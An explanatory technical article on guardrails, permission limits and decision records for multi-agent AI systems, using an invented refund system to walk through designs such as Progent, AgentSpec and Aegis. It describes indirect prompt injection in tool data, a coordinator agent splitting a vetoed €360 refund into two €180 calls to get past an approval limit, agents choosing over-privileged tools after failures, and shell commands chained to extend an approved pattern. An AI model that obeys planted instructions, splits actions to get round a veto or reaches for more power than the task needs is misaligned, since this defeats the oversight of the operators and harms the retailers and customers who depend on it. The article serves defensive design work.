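# Guardrails and decision records for multi-agent AI systems: limiting actions, checking them as they happen and documenting vetoes

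## What guardrails, vetoes and decision records are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search or a payment service, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or results to one another. Because agents act through their tools, an agent can mistakenly pay the wrong person, delete a file or send a customer's address to a stranger. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the agent's reasoning that constrains what it does. A veto is a decision, by a rule, a model or a person, that stops a proposed action before it takes effect. A decision record stores one proposed action, the verdict on it, the reasons for the verdict and the outcome.

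A guardrail operates outside the agent's own reasoning because the model may fail to follow an instruction. If an agent's instructions forbid refunds above €200, that rule is only text in the model's input, and the model may ignore it, especially if a customer's message asks for more. Code that blocks every payment above €200 works regardless of what the model concludes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accordingly recommends access controls over prompts for keeping an agent away from a tool.

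### A refund system

Suppose a retailer hands its refund requests to four agents. A coordinator agent reads each customer's message and divides up the work. A records agent looks up orders, and two payments agents send the money back. The system handles 1,000 requests a day with about ten tool calls each, which adds up to roughly 10,000 actions. It may issue refunds of up to €200 without a person's approval, and it may pay out at most €25,000 a day in total.

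The retailer is invented, but its arrangement is standard. IMDA calls it the supervisor pattern, in which one agent coordinates specialist agents and calls on them much as it would call on a tool. This helps security because the retailer can give each specialist its own narrow permissions, whereas a single agent doing the whole job would need all of them at once.

### How model output becomes an action

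A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To let the model act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. An agent uses a tool by making a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function that reads or changes something outside the model. When the model's output contains a tool call in the right format, the surrounding program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for another reason.

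Now a customer writes that a €60 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The coordinator passes the order number to the records agent, which makes several tool calls to fetch the order, the delivery date and any earlier refunds, and returns a summary. The coordinator accepts the claim and gives the job to one of the payments agents, which produces something like this:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "48213", "amount_eur": 60}}
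```

No money has moved yet, because the line is only text until the retailer's software runs the function it names. Before that happens, the retailer can add an enforcement point, where a proposed action waits until software has applied the policy, the written rules for such actions. Here the €60 refund is below €200 and keeps the day's payouts below €25,000, so the software calls the payment service and returns the result to the agent. The coordinator then writes to the customer. If the kettle had cost €240, the software would have vetoed the call and returned an error stating that refunds above €200 need a person's approval. The coordinator could then have passed the proposal to a member of staff to decide, which is called an escalation. When a person reverses a veto or an approval, it is called an override.

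The payment service can check the call again at its own end. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, puts a client on the agent's side and a server on the tool's side. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit the rate of calls. Most of its rules for clients are recommendations, including that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and that a person always be able to deny a call, so a system can conform to the protocol without a human veto.

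Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The developer's program usually gets no notice of a call to these tools until it has finished, which is too late to block it. A retailer that wants to veto such calls itself has to leave those tools switched off.

The kettle refund has two histories, its provenance and its delegation chain. Its provenance is the earlier messages, data and actions that may have influenced it: the complaint, the order data and the records agent's summary. Its delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which the authority for it passed, in this case from the manager who put the system into service to the coordinator and then the payments agent. The customer's message is part of the provenance, but the customer is not in the delegation chain, because customers can request refunds but not authorise them.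 Language models do not reliably keep the two histories apart, because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe in *KAIROS* how indirect prompt injection exploits this. Someone plants an instruction in a web page, file or message that the agent will read, and the agent carries it out with permissions it legitimately holds.

### Action space and autonomy

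An agent's action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is how freely it decides what to do. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, though people often conflate them when they call an agent "powerful". IMDA illustrates this with software engineering agents. One can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or along a fixed procedure, so it has a large action space and little autonomy. Another can search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault but can't change anything, so it has more autonomy and a smaller action space.

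In the refund system, a payments agent is like the heavily supervised engineer. It can move the retailer's money but decides almost nothing, because the coordinator has already specified the order and the amount. The records agent plans its own searches but has read-only access.

IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that determine how bad a failure would be, and autonomy among those that determine how likely one is. Giving the payments agents stricter instructions may make wrong refunds less frequent, but it doesn't limit their size. To do that, the retailer has to change what the payment tool will accept.

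### Why checking one step at a time is not enough

A chatbot filter can catch many problems by judging each answer separately, but agents can cause harm through a combination of steps that each pass inspection.

Suppose a customer wants a €360 refund for a coffee machine. A payments agent proposes the full amount, and the software vetoes the call with the error "refunds above €200 need a person's approval". The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass errors of this kind back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The coordinator, which still aims to satisfy the customer, splits the refund between two payments agents, €180 each, instead of asking a member of staff. Both calls pass because each obeys the written rule, and €360 leaves the account without a person's approval, even though nobody attacked the system.

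The daily limit also can't be checked from a single call. After 125 refunds of €200 each, the €25,000 is used up, and the next refund breaches the limit even though its call looks like the others. If the two payments agents kept separate running totals, they could pay out €50,000 between them without either total exceeding the limit.

Sometimes the information needed to judge an action isn't available until later. Hempel and colleagues describe a coding agent that follows an online guide and installs a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Legitimate projects do this routinely. The script's purpose becomes clear only when it runs and tries to send a secret key to an outsider. A check that has to allow or refuse such scripts at installation will either let some attacks through or block ordinary work. In their tests, a version of KAIROS that refused every step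 its rules could not clear completed 42.7% of harmless tasks. A version that held doubtful steps back, let the agent continue provisionally and decided later completed 85.1%, with no measurable loss of security.

Having several agents makes the problem worse because each works from the messages it receives. If the records agent misreads a €20 order as €200, the payments agent receives only the wrong figure. IMDA mentions another possibility, in which a support agent grants refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points to price collusion, which no agent can commit alone. It also notes that agents can start other agents, so stopping the original may not stop the harm.

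### The reference monitor

The idea of putting an enforcement point between a program and everything it might access is over fifty years old. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that existing machines could not support this safely. The panel worried most about malicious users, who have legitimate access and write programs to get at things they should not. An agent influenced by a planted instruction is in much the same position as such a user.

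The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker could alter it. It must always be invoked, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to be completely analysed and tested, a condition that Anderson equates with being capable of proof in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972).

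The HIS 635, a machine of the period, shows how the requirements can conflict. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that confinement while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the check, the check was far too large to verify, since with supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The panel did not accept test attacks as a substitute for verification. Anderson observed that when such an attack fails, one can conclude only that the state of the system's security is unknown.

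Several systems from 2026 apply the concept to agents and show its limits. In *Agenra* (2026), the agent proposes tool calls, and a monitor whose core functions carry machine-checked proofs compares them with the policy. The proofs partly meet the 1972 demand for a mechanism that can be proved correct, although users still have to trust the compiler and the runtime. A check on tool calls also covers only the actions an agent declares. If a payments agent could write and run scripts and had access to the payment service's password, a script could order refunds without any `issue_refund` call. Hempel and colleagues therefore move the check to the boundary of the isolated machine on which the agent runs, where a tool call and a script both appear as the same file and network operations. This covers more actions but makes them harder to interpret, because a refund call includes the amount and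 a raw network request may not. *Tether* (2026) addresses a related problem with terminal commands, whose wording does not make their effects explicit, by inferring their meaning from the operations they trigger.

Many developers use a second language model to review what the first proposes. Such a reviewer does not meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, because nobody can verify it completely and the text it reads may mislead it too. Hempel and colleagues use one only for cases their written rules leave undecided, and they do not count it as part of the trusted core.

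*Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. This is what went wrong with the coffee machine, where no rule added up the refunds on one order.

### Preventing an action, recording it and answering for it

Monitoring agents became a public policy question much more recently. In 2024, Chan and colleagues argued for "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. They assessed three measures: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Monitoring and logging are separate choices. A filter can delete an abusive chat message without keeping a copy, and some cloud providers already offered business customers abuse monitoring with no lasting logs. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be designed to record their activities automatically and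 in detail, but that visibility remained limited.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone examining the system afterwards can establish whether it kept to its rules and who or what was to blame for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. The paper divides auditability into five conditions.

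In the coffee machine example, a log of completed payments would show two refunds of €180, each correct in amount and within the limit. Without a record of the vetoed €360 attempt, an auditor would have little reason to suspect that the two refunds got around a veto. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem with an email that a policy check blocks and a person approves after the agent has rewritten it. Decision records therefore have to include vetoes as well as completed actions. Their value also depends on coverage and integrity. Coverage is the share of actions taken that a check or record captures. At 10,000 actions a day, 99% coverage misses 100 of them. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has changed or removed a stored record unnoticed.

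The same software can both block actions and record them, since it already has the details of each action it holds for checking. Nian and colleagues report that their tool Aegis, which checks each call and writes a signed record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model typically takes to respond. However, they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and Aegis records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. In the refund system, it would record the payments agents that sent €180 each, but might not record the coordinator that split the claim.

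## Setting limits on what each agent may do

Most limits on agents follow the principle of least privilege, under which each agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle for computer systems in 1975. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps and developers are tempted to give it every tool it might need. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply the principle: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned, and the authority given to a sub-agent.

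### From a list of tools to a set of permissions

Setting limits starts with an inventory of every tool and the systems it can reach. The inventory needs more than tool names, because a tool called "order search" may have access to the whole customer database. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents under a host program's control. It lists plugins and sub-agents among the threats because either can add actions that the user did not expect. The inventory therefore also has to cover anything the tools can install or start, and any passwords the agent can reach.

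The next step is to sort the actions by whether they read or write data, whether anyone can undo them, and how much harm they could do. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles internal IT requests, scoring each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

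*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns numerical weights to a similar scale. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3. Irreversible actions have a weight of 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they involve other people or money. A refund belongs in the top class because the retailer can't count on getting the money back.

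After sorting, the developer removes the tools the task does not need. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need a general web search.

The tools that remain need limits on their arguments. In one of the banking tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, an agent reads a landlord's notice and increases a standing order for the rent. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing order to an attacker. The legitimate change and the theft are calls to the same tool, so a list of permitted tool names can't separate them. Across 97 tasks, a list of exactly the tools each task required still let through 35.5% of the unnecessary calls, weighted by harm. A list that also fixed the arguments let through 0.2%. The researchers took those arguments from the benchmark's solutions, which no developer has in advance.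 Even so, the list blocked about 9% of the calls that a typical task needed.

The last limits to set are budgets and expiry times. A limit on each call does not stop an agent from repeating the call. If the retailer capped refunds at €200 but set no daily limit, 1,000 requests in a day could cost it €200,000, even with only one refund per request. The daily budget reduces the maximum to €25,000. IMDA also recommends that an agent's authority expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and that the agent be unable to transfer it. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The credential is valid only for that payroll cycle.

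### The permission table of the refund system

For the retailer, the procedure might produce the following table. The software refuses any call that is not in it.

| Agent | Tool | Effect | Limits on arguments | Budget and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | `assign_task` | Starts work by another agent | Records agent or payments agents; current request only | 10 tasks per request |
| Coordinator | `reply_to_customer` | Write, irreversible | Address on the customer's account only | 3 messages per request |
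| Coordinator | `ask_staff` | Passes a proposal to a person | Current request only | No limit |
| Records agent | `get_order` | Read | Orders of the customer who wrote; no card numbers or addresses | 8 calls per request |
| Payments agents | `issue_refund` | Write, irreversible | Order in the current request; above €0 and up to €200, never more than the customer paid; original payment method only | One refund per order; permission lapses after 15 minutes; €25,000 a day for both agents together |

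The coordinator reads whatever customers write, but it can't move money. The payments agents can, but `issue_refund` has no argument for a bank account, so a planted instruction can't redirect a refund to a stranger. The limit of one refund per order would have stopped the second €180 refund for the coffee machine, provided the payment service counts refunds from both payments agents together.

Suppose the retailer had given the records agent a general `search_orders` tool instead of `get_order`. This tool only reads data, so a hurried developer would probably put it in the lowest risk class. Then a customer writes that a parcel is missing and asks for the names and addresses of everyone nearby who received a delivery that day. The records agent runs the search, and the coordinator sends the result to the customer's own address, which its permissions allow. The search changed no data, but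 the retailer can't take the addresses back. If each search returned 50 orders, the eight permitted calls could expose 400 orders in answer to one complaint.

The search is too broad because it lets the model choose whose orders to retrieve. With `get_order`, the retailer's software takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any identity the model supplies. It also removes addresses, which aren't needed to assess a cracked kettle lid.

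### Three ways to impose a limit

The retailer can keep the coordinator from issuing refunds in three ways. It can leave the coordinator without a refund tool or a password for the payment service, which is a structural limit. It can provide the tool but have a program block the coordinator's calls to it, which is a rule-based limit. Or it can write "do not issue refunds yourself" in the coordinator's instructions, which is a prompt-layer limit.

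A structural limit gives the strongest guarantee, because an agent can't use a tool or password it doesn't have, whatever the model reads or concludes. The guarantee fails if there is another route to the same system, such as a script on a machine where the password is stored. A structural limit is also blunt, since an agent that needs a tool only once a month can't have it unless someone builds a narrower version. Terminal 3 applied the idea to data as well as tools. Its payroll agent receives only reference codes for employees, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing their salaries or bank details.

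Rule-based limits are more fine-grained. A program can allow a refund of €200 and refuse one of €201, whatever the customer's message says. But writing the rules takes work. The comparison of defences in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) required new handwritten policies for three agents that an existing set of rules did not cover. Rules also block some legitimate calls.

Limits written into an agent's prompt take only a sentence or two to add, but they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Every tool could do the job, but three had more power than the job required, and the weaker tools returned temporary errors. Six of the eleven models chose a stronger tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the weaker ones. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool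 immediately in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models with an instruction to use the least powerful sufficient tool, with labels showing each tool's power, and with both. With neither, Qwen3.5-397B used a more powerful tool than it needed at some point in 77.2% of tasks. The instruction reduced this to 53.5%, and the instruction and labels together reduced it to 39.3%. GPT-5.2 went from 16.0% to 2.4% with both. Given the instruction alone, the small model Qwen3-8B tried more of the weaker tools first but still used a stronger one about as often as before. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it.

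Instructions are still worth writing because they influence what an agent does within the other limits. IMDA prefers access controls but accepts that a model may be the best safeguard against risks that nobody can define in fixed rules, such as harmful content.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a rule-based system that several later studies have tested again. Each of its rules allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on the arguments. For the kettle refund, two rules might look like this, in a slightly simplified form of Progent's notation:

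```text
forbid issue_refund when { 200 < amount_eur }, fallback request user inspection
allow  issue_refund when { order = "48213" and 0 < amount_eur and amount_eur <= 60 }
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. It refers a €240 refund to a person. A €60 refund on order 48213 passes, but the same refund on another order fails because no rule allows it. When Progent refuses a call, the program can stop the agent, ask a person or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

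Writing rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read any outside data. As the agent works, the model can propose changes based on what the tools return. That is risky, because a tool result may contain planted instructions. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

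A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the policy at first allows refunds of up to €200 on order 48213. Once the records agent has found that the kettle cost €60, lowering the limit to €60 narrows the policy. Allowing a €10 refund on a different order expands it, even though the amount is smaller, because the old policy did not permit that call. Shi and colleagues use the term monotonic confinement for the property that, without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

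Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. GPT-4o, now an old model, ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do. They also ran a system much like the retailer's, with a coordinator and six specialist agents under one shared policy. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it.

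Progent's guarantee prevents a policy from loosening without approval, but does not ensure that the policy is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism, and adds that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text output and that a poisoned tool result may lead to looser rules. The approval step prevents this loosening only if the approver rejects the change.

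Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, but the refund system's requests come from the retailer's customers, and some of them will lie. If a model drafted the policy from a dishonest complaint, it could write the customer's demands into the rules. The retailer would have to rely on what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write in advance. Task-specific rules cannot override their prohibitions.

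Sharma and colleagues later measured how much unnecessary power Progent leaves agents, whether or not an attacker uses it. They tested its policies on calls that the AgentDojo tasks did not need. With Anthropic's Sonnet-5 writing the policies, Progent allowed 10.3% of these calls, weighted by harm and counted at the earliest point where each could occur. With policy changes switched off, it allowed 16%, so the changes cut the share by more than a third without refusing more of the calls the tasks needed. In the rent task, however, Progent would also have let the agent set the rent to 0.01 instead of 1,200, because the rule specified the right tool but did not limit the amount.

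### Agents and tools that are hard to limit

Progent's rules depend on tool calls with meaningful names and arguments, which some agents don't make. A computer-use agent views the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can do almost anything a person at the same computer could. Its calls amount to "click at this position", and the same click might open an order or refund it. Shi and colleagues exclude such agents from Progent's scope and suggest that later work might confine clicks to certain regions of the screen.

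It is more practical to limit what the computer can reach. The retailer could run a computer-use agent on an isolated machine that can open only the order system, and give the agent its own staff account, with the €200 cap enforced by the payment service. The account's limits then apply to every click. Logging the agent in as a manager would undo this, because the agent could then do everything the manager is allowed to do.

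A shell, which runs typed commands, is similarly general. IMDA describes how a developer using the coding assistant CodeBuddy might permanently approve a command pattern that downloads a page of documentation. A later command can begin the same way and then use `&&` to add a second instruction that writes a file, which the approval also covers if it is based only on the opening words. CodeBuddy monitors for suspicious commands and asks for fresh approval even when the pattern is on the approved list. Where the task permits, a separate download tool that accepts only listed addresses is safer, because it can't run the second instruction. Developers who need a shell have to control the operations that its commands trigger, as KAIROS and *Tether* do.

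Nobody can foresee what some tasks will require. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege in such cases but offer no answer. The usual approach is to start with few permissions and add more on request, with a person approving the important ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a shift in this direction, from permissions fixed at the start to permissions that software adjusts at each step. It also warns that a manipulated prompt can lead to requests for more permissions than the task requires.

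### What tight limits cost

Critics of tight limits argue that they remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. The best evidence comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way, for example when a checkout page requires it to log in first. The tasks take seven steps on average, with about 33 tools available.

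GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defence and 7% with Progent. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 52% to 25%. GPT-4o completed 8% with Tool Filter, which selects the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest, and none with CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads outside data. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policy-writing model struggled to set accurate permissions for so many tools, and that its errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. This problem did not show up in earlier tests because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. For the same reason, the finding that only 6% of policy changes need approval may not hold for open-ended work.

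One reply is that bad policies caused the losses, and that better ones would reduce them. Sharma and colleagues found that Progent did not reduce task completion on AgentDojo when Sonnet-5 wrote the policies, and lowered it by about 5 percentage points when the smaller Haiku-4.5 did. AC4A, whose policies are also model-written, lowered it by 35 and 46 points with the same two models, respectively. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that ideal policies stopped every attack in AgentDojo's standard form. Task completion fell moderately in three of the benchmark's four areas and rose in the fourth. These results show that the quality of the rules matters a great deal, but they don't refute Li and colleagues, because they come from AgentDojo, whose tasks rarely change course.

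Another reply is that people can approve actions the rule-writers did not foresee. Li and colleagues told their agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so their figures don't show how many more tasks would have succeeded with a person's approval.

Developers could also rely on a model trained to resist planted instructions. One such model, Meta SecAlign, completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks when not under attack, but 9% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with less than 2% for Progent with GPT-4o. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an assistant that handles varied, low-risk errands, but it is a poor one for an agent that can send money, unless other limits cap the loss.

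The refund system is an easier case than either benchmark because its requests follow a few patterns and its agents need only five tools. The retailer can write the rules by hand, and the main burden is staff time. If 40 of its 1,000 daily requests exceed the €200 limit and staff spend three minutes on each, the reviews take two hours a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring this burden, delays and wrongful refusals as well as the number of attacks prevented. If staff approve nearly all of the 40, the retailer could consider a higher limit, but it would have to weigh the hours saved against a larger loss from each wrong refund.

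## Checking each action before it takes effect

The retailer's permission table works only if software checks each proposed action against it before the action runs. Many agent-monitoring products do not do this. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) note in *AEGIS* that tools such as Langfuse and Arize can record a harmful call, but only after the agent has attempted it.

### One check, step by step

When a payments agent proposes a €60 refund for the kettle on order 48213, the retailer's software holds the tool call, and the agent waits as it would for any tool result.

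The software then gathers the facts needed to apply the policy. The call contains only an order number and an amount, so the software looks up the price the customer paid, any earlier refund on the order and the day's total so far in the retailer's own database. It should not take these facts from the agent's messages, because the agent may be repeating something untrue. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline agent with a simulated customer who lied to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. With a check that read the booking record, the agent handled the case correctly in all 16 runs. Without the check, it did so at most once in 16.

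Next, the software applies each rule to the facts and reaches a verdict. It can allow the call, deny it with a reason, change it or escalate it to a person. For example, if the agent asked for €65, the software could reduce the payment to €60, the price of the kettle. It would then have to report the lower amount to the agent so that the coordinator doesn't promise the customer €65.

Escalation leaves a delay between the check and the action. If an employee approves a €240 refund after an hour, someone else may have refunded the same order in the meantime. The software should check the facts again before it releases the call, and it must release exactly the call that the employee saw.

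Yuan and colleagues' tool, Aegis, follows much the same sequence. It intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks, extracts the text from each call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database command hidden in a search term. It then applies the operator's own policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds would add up to 83 seconds over the retailer's 10,000 daily actions.

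The perfect score is weak evidence that the patterns would catch new attacks, because the 48 test attacks came from published techniques in much the same categories as the patterns. All six wrongful stops were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which is also common in attacks. At the same rate, the retailer would have 120 wrongful stops a day, but the real number could be much lower because its agents don't write database queries. Aegis's patterns would miss the two €180 refunds for the coffee machine because neither call looks like an attack, so the retailer needs its own rule to catch them.

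### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. With it, the retailer could forbid refunds on orders that the system has not read:

```text
rule @refund_needs_order
trigger issue_refund
check
    !order_was_read
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that starts the check, in this case a proposed call to `issue_refund`. The check contains one or more predicates, which are functions that return true or false, and `!` means "not". If every predicate is true, the agent has broken the rule and the software carries out the enforcement. The predicates therefore describe the forbidden situation, though it is easy to describe the permitted one by mistake.

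AgentSpec offers four kinds of enforcement. `stop` ends the task, and `user_inspection` lets a person decide whether to proceed. `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance. `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule it broke and prompts it for a better step.

The language has no built-in concept of an order, so a developer has to write `order_was_read` as an ordinary Python function, and a mistake in that function won't be visible in the rule. In one test, a household robot agent received instructions such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. The rule against this used a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and treated anything not on the list as forbidden.

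With AgentSpec, the robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. This result is close to a best case, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules from a few examples, 95.6% of the tasks the rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed 29% of the risky tasks.

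### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A refund call doesn't show whether the system has read the order, so the software has to store what happened earlier. AgentSpec can give a predicate the whole run so far, but most rules need much less. `order_was_read` needs only one yes-or-no value per order, the limit of one refund per order needs a list of refunded orders, and the daily budget needs a running total.

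The software should set these values from tool results. It should mark order 48213 as read when `get_order` has returned that order, not when an agent reports reading it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record called a pending obligation, which stays true while an approval required by an earlier step is missing.

Even simple rules based on an agent's call history can block calls that should go through. Reddy and colleagues tested one that stopped their airline agent from changing any record it had not read in the current session. It blocked 90 calls, 20 of which were part of the correct solution. Such a rule could easily cause a worse problem in the refund system, where the records agent reads the orders and the payments agents refund them. If the rule checked only a payments agent's own history, it would block every refund. The system has to keep a history for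 each customer request that includes the calls of all the agents working on it.

### What stopping an agent can enforce

Some rules are beyond any check that can only stop an agent, however well someone writes it. Fred Schneider worked out this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He described such checks as security automata, which are machines that move between states as they observe a program's actions and halt the program when no permitted move remains. The rule about reading orders needs two states:

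| State | `get_order` succeeds | `issue_refund` | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order not read | Move to "order read" | Stop the agent | No change |
| Order read | No change | No change | No change |

Let P be the set of acceptable runs. A check that can only halt the agent can enforce P only if every unacceptable run σ goes wrong at a definite point:

σ ∉ P ⇒ σ has a finite beginning τ such that τρ ∉ P for every continuation ρ.

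The rule "No refund before the order is read" is what computer scientists call a safety property, because once the agent issues a premature refund, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The check can therefore block the refund just before the agent issues it.

"Every valid refund is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because the payment could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so there is no point at which the run has definitely failed. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer gets nothing. A five-day deadline would create a definite moment of failure, but stopping the agent then still wouldn't pay the customer.

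Halting also fails when two actions must happen together. If every refund needs an entry in the accounts, halting an agent between the two leaves the accounts wrong. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described edit automata, which can suppress and insert actions as well as halt a program. A check of this kind could hold the refund until the agent proposes the matching entry, then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the held action. The check could also insert a missing refund itself, but it would then be doing much of the agents' work, and would need access to the payment service and a reliable way to recognise a valid claim.

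A more modest option is to run a check when an agent tries to finish. AgentSpec can trigger a rule at that point, so the retailer could refuse to close a request while an approved refund remains unpaid. *Think Before You Act* (2026) applies the idea to telecom support agents, which often give up too early. Before an agent passes a customer to a person, a check looks for required troubleshooting steps. If the agent has skipped any, the check sends it back once, but can't make it carry them out.

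The choice of which actions to check also matters. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that even an infallible checker can guarantee that agents follow a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from that procedure. Suppose the retailer checks refunds but not messages, and the coordinator tells a customer that a €240 refund has gone through before anyone has approved it. The check on `issue_refund` can still block the payment, but nobody can unsend the message.

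### Fixed rules and models as checkers

A fixed rule can compare a refund with the price of a kettle, but it can't determine whether a photograph shows a cracked lid or whether a customer clearly agreed to a replacement. For example, a comparison in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used three AgentSpec rules, which covered destructive file deletion, sending data to outside servers and access to system files. The failures under study included agents drifting from their role or rewriting their goal, which can happen without any of those operations.

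A second language model can assess whether an agent should take an action, but it makes its own errors. Im (2026) studied these errors in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy and use tools that change a database. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change it should not have made. GPT-4.1 mini read the finished conversations and approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved 6. With the policy document as well, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of 55 entirely correct conversations.

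A fixed rule gives the same result every time, even if that result is wrong. Reddy and colleagues wrote a rule about baggage allowances that blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were correct. Such a rule is at least easy to diagnose, because a developer can rerun a blocked call and find the line of code responsible.

ActGov combines the two approaches. A model answers narrow questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of answers that would make the rules violate a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the developers revise the rules. The resulting proof covers only the rules, not the model's answers. If the model wrongly attributes an attacker's address to the user, the rules may allow the call even though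 the rules themselves are correct.

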